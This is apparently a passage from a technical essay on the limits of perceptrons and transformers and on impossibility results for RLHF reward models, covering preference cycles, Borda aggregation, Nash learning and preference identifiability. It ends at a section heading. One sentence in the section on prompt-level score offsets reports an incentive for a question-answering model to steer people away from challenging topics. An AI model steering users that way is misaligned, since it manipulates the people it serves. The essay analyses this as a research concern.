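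### What a hidden layer adds, and what training adds

The theorems put no limit on networks with a hidden layer (adjustable units between the input and the output) if those units can receive the whole input. One hidden unit is enough for XOR. With weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs and $-2$ times the hidden unit's output, and switches on when the sum exceeds 0.5.

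| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

A network with $n$ hidden units can compute parity on $n$ inputs. The first hidden unit switches on if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit weights them $+1, -1, +1, \ldots$, so the total is 1 when the count is odd and 0 when it is even. This network is consistent with Minsky and Papert's theorem because its hidden units read every input. The premise that a detector must read only a few inputs no longer holds, but each hidden unit still does nothing more complicated than a weighted sum.

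Researchers knew in the 1960s that hidden layers could do such things, but, as Olazaran explains, they lacked a good way to train them. Rosenblatt's 1962 list of open problems includes finding an efficient way to adjust the connections before the last layer. This was hard because a threshold unit is either on or off. A small change to a hidden unit's weight usually has no effect on the answer, so the error doesn't indicate which way to move the weight.

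In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation, which others had found earlier in various forms. It replaces the on-off switch with a smooth curve such as $\sigma$, the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. Every weight then has some effect on the error, and the chain rule of calculus gives its size. For a network with one output $o$, a target $t$ and error $E = \frac{1}{2}(o-t)^2$, the effect of the weight $w_{ij}$ from input $x_i$ to hidden unit $h_j$ is

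$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}} = (o - t)\; o(1-o)\; v_j \; h_j(1-h_j)\; x_i$$

where $v_j$ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure called gradient descent.

So backpropagation gave researchers a practical way to find weights they already knew existed, but it didn't extend what networks could represent. It had difficulties in networks with many layers, and it had no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because gradient descent can get stuck at weights that no small change improves.

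The first results were modest. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, discusses a network that learned XOR after 2,232 training examples, or 558 passes through the same four cases. He asks whether it is more impressive that the machine learned at all or that it learned so slowly. Learning XOR showed that a hidden layer could be trained, but not how well the method would work on larger problems.

### What Minsky and Papert believed but did not prove

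Near the end of their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert turn to networks with more layers. They see no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues carry over, but they present this as a judgement rather than a result. They call it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and add that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines.

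Minsky and Papert then made a stronger statement in their 1971 progress report, about "Gamba perceptrons". They define these as threshold units that feed into another threshold unit, so in modern terms they have a hidden layer. According to Harvey Cohen, a researcher at the same MIT laboratory, Minsky and Papert told funders in the report that virtually nothing was known about what these machines could compute, and that they believed the machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Parity is a counterexample, because the network that computes it with $n$ hidden units is a Gamba perceptron, and no perceptron of order below $n$ can compute it.

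In the 1988 expanded edition, Minsky and Papert said that little significant had changed since 1969. They predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would not scale up, because of local minima (where training gets stuck), extremely large weights and slow convergence. They also thought that any single uniform machine would fail, and that intelligence needs many different small mechanisms. This was again a prediction without a proof, and it failed. Developers now use gradient descent to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, most of them in many copies of the same few components.

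Minsky and Papert's intuitions had some basis, since they knew perceptrons as well as anyone did and the growth of weights for parity was a real warning. But Papert recalls that when they tried to prove their intuitions about perceptrons, it could take years to confirm one or find that it was seriously flawed. If their intuitions were that unreliable for the simplest machines, those intuitions deserved less trust for more complicated machines that nobody could yet analyse.

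In a later interview on Web of Stories, a collection of recorded recollections, Minsky still called it a "rumor" that reinforcing the machine in a slightly different way could overcome the limits. He was right about the machines in the theorems, since no training method lets a low-order perceptron compute parity. But neural network researchers had moved to different machines, so the theorems no longer limited them.

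### How a narrow result became a verdict on a field

Critics pointed out the gap at the time. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that enthusiasts would not consider the simple perceptron typical. They were more interested in networks with several layers and feedback. Block wrote that they saw the simple version as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert treated it as "the final structure". Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network project at Stanford, told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics but that Minsky and Papert had defined perceptrons "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything".

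Both objections concern the method class, and both are fair. They would have been stronger if Block or Widrow had been able to train the larger networks. Block conceded that work on them had been difficult, and could say only that their potential was "mostly unexplored".

Block also objected to the choice of tasks. People can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. The book's cover shows two spiral patterns, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to tell which is which by looking. Rosenblatt wanted to imitate human perception, so a machine with the same weakness was arguably a success. But people can count the dots or trace the line with a finger if they need to, and a perceptron can't, which weakens this defence. Rosenblatt himself didn't dismiss the problem. In 1962 he had described separating a figure from its background, which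 is closely related to connectedness, as one of the two most baffling obstacles to progress.

Olazaran attributes the broader interpretation of the book mostly to the circumstances of the time. By the mid-1960s, researchers in symbolic AI, a rival approach based on programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, had better access to computers and to the largest funder, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). They also benefited from the idea that there was no serious alternative. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. That evidence was partly circular, because the supposed refutation of neural networks was one reason so few people were working on a competitor.

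Olazaran argues that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling, because scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way. That seems too strong for the theorems, which nobody refuted, but he is right that the theorems did not compel anyone to accept a conclusion about neural networks as a whole.

Papert largely agrees that people read too much into the book. He writes that it demonstrated much less than they believed and misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the approach. He admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and says that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort go into misleading attempts at practical applications. But he says that more than half the book describes what perceptrons can do, and he puts most of the blame on a habit in AI of asking whether a mechanism is good or bad in general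 instead of which tasks it suits.

### Did the book cause the fall in funding?

University lecture notes on *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* give the usual account that misreadings of the theorems led researchers to abandon neural networks almost completely for over a decade. Minsky gave a similar account in 1981, saying that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". By 1988, he and Papert instead attributed the decline of perceptron research to its own unsolved problems.

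The dates favour the second explanation, at least for the book itself. Olazaran found that two of the three main American groups had left the field before 1969. Widrow's group had moved to adaptive filters and antennas, where its methods worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and turned to a robot called Shakey. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach the group the programming language of symbolic AI.

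Rosenblatt's group was the third. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, the group's main sponsor, said that well before the book came out, Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums. The office could offer around \$40,000 to \$50,000, while ARPA could fund hundreds of thousands or even millions, but Denicoff said Rosenblatt wasn't offering a large practical benefit. American science funding in general also grew more slowly from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 then required research to have direct military relevance, and a colleague said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had lost nearly all his grants because of it.

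The book's arguments may still have contributed to the field's decline, because Minsky had been making them in public since the late 1950s. In 1961 he wrote that perceptrons could probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts. Charles Rosen, who led the Stanford Research Institute group, complained that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". The book itself probably confirmed a decline that was already well under way, and the failure to train hidden layers would have hurt the field in any case.

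### The same question about transformers

Researchers have since proved similar limits for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer reads a whole text at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from the others.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) returned to parity and proved that no transformer of fixed size can compute it for inputs of every length if each attention unit can draw on only one position at a time. The proof fixes some of the inputs so that the output depends on only a few of the rest, whereas parity depends on all of them. Real transformers take a weighted average over all positions. For these, Hahn showed that changing one input out of $n$ moves the output by an amount that shrinks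 roughly as $1/n$. Since changing one input always reverses the right answer, the model's confidence must fall towards chance as the input gets longer.

The second result had a premise that was easy to miss. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a transformer, built by hand, that always gets parity right. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the network's internal numbers and can magnify tiny differences, can make its confidence as high as one likes. In practice, transformers still have trouble learning parity. *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that the weights that work are isolated, so small changes ruin the result and training is unlikely to find them. In the 1960s, solutions that used hidden layers also existed but were hard to reach.

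Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a broader limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic limits on the precision of its numbers can compute only what a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold units can compute. These are the same kind of unit that produces a perceptron's output. Such circuits can compute parity, as the network with $n$ hidden units shows. Most complexity theorists believe that they can't do some other tasks, such as deciding whether a path links two points in a graph of any size. Nobody has proved this, so the conclusion that transformers can't do these tasks is conditional on it.

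All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. Language models usually produce an answer one piece at a time and read back what they have written, so they can write out intermediate steps before answering. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, a model can write the running answer after each digit (odd, odd, even, odd), with a single XOR at each step. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate any machine with a fixed, finite memory that reads its input once. If it grows as a polynomial in the length, and layer normalisation is changed slightly, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial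 time.

Intermediate steps can also help with training. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a harder version of the task, in which the model must discover which inputs count towards the parity. They proved that gradient-based training on final answers alone needs a very large number of updates, but that a simple transformer can learn the task in a single update if it is also trained on the intermediate parities.

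This method is slow, taking about a thousand written steps for a thousand digits. For some tasks, adding layers can take less time. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can decide whether a path links two points if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so that each doubling of the input adds a constant number of layers.

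## Proofs that one score cannot represent people's preferences

Adding a hidden layer removed the perceptron's structural limits, but extra layers can't change the fact that a reward model gives every answer a single number. Casper and colleagues thought it "trivial" that one reward function can't represent a diverse society. Later proofs make this claim precise. Some apply only to RLHF as developers usually run it, some to every method that uses one score, and some to any group decision.

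### Three labellers, three answers

Suppose three people rank three answers to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

A score that matches these majorities would need $r(A) > r(B)$, $r(B) > r(C)$ and $r(C) > r(A)$. The first two give $r(A) > r(C)$, which contradicts the third. The argument doesn't depend on Bradley-Terry or any training procedure, so it applies to every method that gives each answer one score for everybody.

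Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between two options' scores equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. For three options, the score differences from A to B, B to C, and C back to A always add up to zero. But if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by two to one, each choice has log-odds of $\log 2$, and the three add up to $3 \log 2$. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so they predict an even split on each pair, while the true split is 67 to 33.

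*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed model can make this problem worse. If a crude model represents A and C as the same answer, the cycle disappears. A more detailed model can represent them separately, which improves the fit in one way but adds comparisons that no score can match. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

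Part of the difficulty comes from requiring the three people to share one answer, and would remain without scores. Whichever answer they get, two of them will prefer the same alternative, so a committee would have this problem too. The easiest premise to drop is that everyone must get the same answer, since a chatbot could give each person their own favourite. That doesn't help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as which requests the chatbot should refuse.

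### How likely cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, a score can agree with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. If there is no cycle, some answer beats all the others. That answer gets the highest score, the answer that beats all the remaining ones gets the next highest, and so on.

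They then asked how likely a cycle is under the Luce model of how people form rankings. In this model, each answer has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. With at least three labellers and weights within fixed bounds, the chance of at least one cycle among $n$ answers is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive and don't depend on $n$.

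The case of three labellers with equal weights shows why. Three labellers can rank three answers in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, form a cycle. If the $n$ answers are split into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. With 100 answers, the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 85%, and with 300 it is above 99%. Unequal weights replace 1/18 with some other positive number.

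Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models very probably can't capture human preferences accurately. I think this claims more than the theorem shows. In the theorem, a score succeeds only if it agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, so one cycle among 300 answers counts as failure even if the score is right about nearly all of the 44,850 pairs.

The premise about labellers matters more. They all draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, so they don't belong to groups with different values. In the Luce model, the chance that a labeller ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $\log \lambda_i$, so a single score describes the whole population exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population.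 For example, if three answers have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three people produces a cycle one time in thirty, and a large enough panel almost never does. With a large panel and many answers, the remaining cycles are mostly among answers of nearly equal weight, where a wrong order does little harm.

The theorem shows that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe this as happening when the pool of annotators grows.

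Lasting disagreement is another matter. If a third of a population holds each of the three rankings in the opening example, the cycle remains however many people the developers ask. Whether real populations are like this is an empirical question, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often majorities of people form cycles over chatbot answers. The nearest evidence is indirect:

- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of exam questions for language models. However, the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output.
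- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a more general preference model on cycles that the researchers had built on purpose, by judging different pairs on different criteria.
- Liu and colleagues divided an imaginary population at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the divisions gave a cycle. Real opinions aren't divided at random.

Dong and colleagues did use human data, but their measure of error also counts choices that depart from the Bradley-Terry formula without forming a cycle. Measuring cycles directly would require many people to compare the same three answers in all three pairs.

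### When a good score exists but training misses it

Even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle, Bradley-Terry training may not find the score that agrees with them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other three labellers rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. But A wins all five votes against B and two of five against C, an average of 70%, while C averages 60%, so training gives A the highest score.

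Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the reason. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the scores end up in the same order as the average win rates. This is the Borda rule, a voting method from the eighteenth century. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each answer freely.)

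Choosing A isn't obviously a mistake, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank C last. Developers who want the majority's choice can still use RLHF if they replace the votes on each pair with the majority's preference before fitting the scores. The fitted scores then rank answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. So this failure comes from one way of preparing the data.

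The Borda rule also depends on which answers are in the pool. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, the other 40% rank it last, and 70% of each group prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60%, and B's is 55%. Adding two paraphrases of C leaves A at 60% but raises B to $(40 + 3 \times 70)/4 = 62.5\%$, so B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind.

Reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can fix this. Halpern and colleagues describe a method from Procaccia and colleagues that does so. It weights each answer by the size of the region of possible answers it represents, so near-copies share one weight. Adding a near-copy then barely changes any score, as long as people's preferences change smoothly between similar answers. Developers still have to decide which answers count as similar.

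A real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. In 2024 Ge and colleagues showed that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, training can produce a model that scores B above A even though every labeller prefers A. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so frequent comparisons, or those between very different answers, can outweigh a unanimous preference between two similar answers.

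*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) asks whether larger models or better data would restore unanimity. Larger models don't guarantee it, because unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. But the paper's construction for polynomials of degree $d$ uses $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. So the result shows that for each model size there is some data set on which unanimity fails, which is much weaker than showing that it fails for every size on the same data set.

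Better data can help when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that such a reward respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the differences between compared options all have the same length. They also proved that even coverage alone isn't enough, and that under both conditions the reward can still contradict a majority whose preferences some weighted-sum reward could match. Dong and colleagues cite the paper as showing that reweighting restores agreement with majorities too, which is the opposite of what it proves.

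*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programs that impose the requirements directly as constraints, so every solution gives a reward function that respects unanimity, and also the majority's ranking when there is no cycle. This suggests that failures to meet these requirements come from how training chooses a score, and are not inevitable when using a single score.

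### Nash learning from human feedback

Cycles do rule out every single score, so one proposed way out is to do without scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, a model reads two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Developers then train the policy as a player in a game against a rival policy, $\pi'$:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

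Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers the first policy's answer to the second's. The solution is the policy that does best against the rival that beats it most often. In the three-labeller example, a policy that always answers A loses two times in three to a rival that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its contests against any rival, and no policy has a better worst case. When one answer beats all the others, as C does with the five labellers, the solution is the policy that always gives that answer.

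The method can therefore represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, and it finds the majority winner whenever one exists. But for 300 answers, a table of pairwise preferences has 44,850 entries, while a reward model needs only 300 scores. The policy also no longer has a fixed target, and developers usually train it against versions of itself. Users may get different answers to the same question on different days.

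Nash learning avoids the limit on single scores, but it is still subject to the limit on collective decisions. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the policy always gives that answer, and the preferences of the other 49% have no effect. Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences because majority winners become rare as the number of possible answers grows, but their result also uses the Luce model. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies of an answer can still change the outcome, however close the copies are. In a cycle, two people out of three will prefer some alternative to whichever answer the policy gives.

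Developers may also want something other than majority rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, 2026) proposes a method that can trade off choosing the majority winner against representing groups in proportion to their size, but mathematics can't determine the right balance.

### How much benefit disagreement can cost

Majorities don't reflect how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average benefit they could have had.

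In their model, each user gets a benefit $u$ between 0 and 1 from each answer and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. With $\eta = 5$, someone who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the first 99.3% of the time.

Suppose about 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 80% get 0.1 from every answer except A, which gives them nothing. With $\eta = 5$, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the minority nearly always picks it and the majority only slightly prefers the alternatives. The other answers also tie with one another. Since every comparison is close to 50/50, a method that sees one comparison per user can't tell which answer is A. But A gives an average benefit of 0.2 and the others give 0.08,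 so picking one of the others reduces the average benefit by a factor of 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues proved that, when each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which is 2.53 for $\eta = 5$ and close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. So the bound limits methods with and without scores, but it wouldn't limit a group whose members could reliably report how much they benefit.

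More data per person might also get around the bound. A user who picks A over one answer and then over another probably belongs to the minority. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on users' preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of users. RLHF and Nash learning don't use this information, and the bound still applies to them however many comparisons each user gives.

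RLHF does worse than Nash learning. If there is no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$. It is at most the square of the bound above, so at most 6.4 for $\eta = 5$. If there is a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

The proof of exponential growth uses three answers, A, B and C. A gives most people a small benefit, while B is loved by a tiny minority. The starting model almost never produces C and the limit keeps it rare, so the policy in effect has to choose between A and B. But nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the scores of A and B depend mostly on how they do against C. B can then score higher than A, which leads the policy to choose B.

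This worst-case result about RLHF depends on comparisons of answers very unlike the starting model's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match the model's. If the exponential loss disappears in that case, developers could avoid it by collecting comparisons of the model's own answers.

### Can one person's values be a reward function?

Casper and colleagues list this as a separate problem because it would remain even if everyone agreed. Part of it is the philosophical question of whether value is one quantity or several that cannot be reduced to one. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

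The mathematical version of the question is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed: that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. Their account starts from a person's preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles over them. Four conditions, familiar from economics, are necessary and sufficient for a score whose expected value represents those preferences:

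- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The score is a sum of rewards for individual steps only if a fifth condition also holds. Putting the same step $t$ before two possible futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. The value of step $t$ followed by future $h$ is then $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$.

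Ordinary preferences can violate these conditions. Suppose a parent would rather flip a coin each night to choose between a pirate story and a dragon story than read the same kind every night. The expected reward of the coin flip is the average of the two stories' rewards, so it can't be higher than both. Scoring a whole week of stories together solves this, because a varied week can get a higher score than a repetitive one.

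Absolute priorities are harder to represent with one score. Suppose someone wants an assistant never to risk lying in order to be more helpful, a preference that violates continuity. If a lie loses 1,000 points and a useful detail earns 2, the assistant will accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of lying to include the detail, because the expected loss is only 1 point. A larger penalty lowers the risk it will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

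Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that rewards that depend only on the current step can't express most tasks that involve several objectives or an aversion to risk. With several objectives, such a reward can generally capture a person's goal only if that goal is a weighted sum of the objectives.

These results limit every method that maximises an expected score, whether or not the score comes from human feedback. They matter less for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Its reward model usually scores the complete answer, so the score doesn't have to be a sum over steps, and any consistent ranking of a finite list of answers can be written as scores. The results matter more for AI agents that act over long periods or take risks on someone's behalf. Even if all five conditions hold, they only guarantee that a suitable reward function exists. People's choices may not contain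 enough information to find it.

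## Proofs about what the data leave undetermined

Even if some reward function describes exactly what a person wants, developers have to infer it from that person's choices. If two reward functions lead to the same choices but make different behaviour optimal, developers need another kind of data or an assumption to rule one out.

### One prompt against another

Bradley-Terry's predictions stay the same when every answer to a prompt gets the same extra score. The extra score, $b(x)$, can be different for each prompt $x$, because it cancels out of every comparison within a prompt:

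$$\big[r(x,y_1)+b(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2)+b(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The extra score could be 5 when the prompt asks for a poem and −300 when it asks a medical question. Comparing poems with poems and medical answers with medical answers can't show whether a good poem is worth more than a good medical answer.

This is harmless if developers only want the policy with the highest average score, since every policy's average rises by the same amount. It does harm when someone compares scores across prompts, such as by withholding every answer that scores below 3. It also does harm when the policy can influence which prompts it gets. Casper and colleagues note that a question-answering model would have an incentive to steer people away from challenging topics, and arbitrary differences between topics could strengthen that incentive.

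Multiplying the scores is more serious. If all the scores for one prompt become ten times larger, the better answer is still better, so a person who never makes mistakes will make the same choices. But the prompt now counts ten times as much in the average. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, which is worth 100, and another makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 to each of the other two answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first has a much higher average score.

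Real training has to weigh prompts against one another because the policy can't give the best answer to all of them, partly because of the KL penalty. Doubling the rewards for a prompt has the same effect as halving $\beta$ for it, so it changes how far the policy moves from its starting model. Limited capacity can also force compromises. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons through a run of Direct Preference Optimization, the model's fit improved overall but had become worse on 27% of the comparisons by the end.

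### What Bradley-Terry recovers, and what it assumes

People do make mistakes, and Bradley-Terry uses the mistakes to estimate how much better one answer is. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, then with enough data this procedure recovers the true probability of each choice, for essentially all the pairs that people compare. If the choices don't follow the formula, the procedure finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them, as measured by an average KL divergence in which frequently compared pairs count more. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the formula held and 6.6 points when it didn't.

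Knowing these probabilities isn't the same as knowing how valuable the answers are. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider people who choose between answers worth $u_1$ and $u_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $r = \log u$, so the same data fit both descriptions perfectly and can't show which is right. If $r$ is the value, a 90% win rate means a lead of 2.2 on any prompt. If $u$ is the value, one answer is worth nine times as much as the other, which could be 9 against 1 or 0.09 against 0.01. Adding a constant to the scores for a prompt multiplies the values of its answers under the second description, so an ambiguity that was harmless under the first becomes harmful.

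Whitfill and Slocum doubt that consistency reflects importance at all. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry treats these improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the model has to estimate how consistent people would be from their choices on other pairs.

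In the earlier example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators overlook option B's value in 60% of cases, so option A, which is always worth 1, would win 60% of the comparisons whether B were worth 2, 10 or 1,000 when recognised. B's average rating would be 0.8, below A's, if it were worth 2 when recognised, and 400 if it were worth 1,000. Casper and colleagues note that comparisons favour a high median over a high average. Ratings would distinguish these cases, but they still reflect only what evaluators notice. If B is really worth 2 every time and evaluators overlook its value in 60% of cases, ratings also put A ahead, even though B is worth more.

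### A proof about every algorithm that uses comparisons

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how well post-training can do with comparisons alone. Post-training, which includes RLHF, is the stage after a language model has learned to continue text. They assume that earlier training has given the language model a fixed set of capabilities, each a way of producing answers, and that post-training only changes which capability handles which query. The language model has far fewer internal representations than there are possible queries, so it has to treat many queries alike.

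This is a simplification, but it has some support. Zhao and colleagues cite findings that training on a single example can work well, and that reasoning behaviours are already present before post-training. They also assume ideal data, where for every query and every pair of capabilities, a labeller who never makes a mistake says which answer is better.

Their smallest example has three queries that the model can't tell apart, so it must use one capability for all of them. The following values fit the example:

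| | Capability A | Capability B | Capability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

RLHF again follows the Borda rule, this time with queries instead of people as the voters. A capability gets two points for each query on which it comes first and one for each on which it comes second, so RLHF chooses A. But C is the most valuable, because it is nearly the best on every query. Switching to another algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because every comparison would come out the same way if C were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, and then A would be the right choice.

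The general theorem covers any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. If queries greatly outnumber capabilities and representations, the algorithm falls short of the best achievable model on at least one objective by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of capabilities.

A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 capabilities and ten equal groups of queries, each with a different favourite capability, and the model can't distinguish the groups. Whatever the algorithm does, it uses at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose the group with that favourite gets a value of 1 from it and almost nothing from any other capability, while every other query gets about 0.01 from each capability. Using that favourite for everything gives an average value of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01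 = 0.109$. The algorithm gets at most $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$, nearly six times worse. The algorithm can't avoid this, because tiny differences in value can produce the same rankings whichever group has the most at stake.

In this case the loss depends entirely on one group having much more at stake than the others. If every group got 1 from its favourite and nothing from the rest, using the ten favourites equally would give an average of 0.1, and no other policy would do better. The rankings could still be the same. The theorem proves that a bad objective exists for each algorithm but doesn't establish how often developers have such objectives. Nobody knows how to count a model's capabilities, so the square root can't be used to predict anything about a particular system.

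Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning is a realistic case. Models trained to reason often backtrack, stopping to reconsider a step. This is usually unnecessary but sometimes corrects an answer, which makes it a compromise like capability C. Zhao and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0 Pro two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and asked it to choose as a human annotator would. It chose the one without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

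This experiment shows that comparisons can discourage backtracking, but it doesn't test the theorem. The judge was an AI, and it was reasonable to prefer the shorter answer because both were correct. Backtracking helps when the direct answer is wrong, and the experiment left out those cases. Whether comparisons favour backtracking overall depends on how common those cases are.

There are also some ways around the theorem. Labellers could call two answers equal unless one is much better. In the table, C would then tie with A on the first two queries and with B on the third, and win its other comparisons, so it would come out ahead. This works only if small differences don't matter. A more general way is to collect a few numerical judgements, which requires people to give meaningful numbers. A result from voting theory, which Zhao and colleagues apply to post-training, shows that a number of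 judgements that grows only as $\log^2 m$ is enough to keep the loss below a constant factor.

### Asking people how much better an answer is

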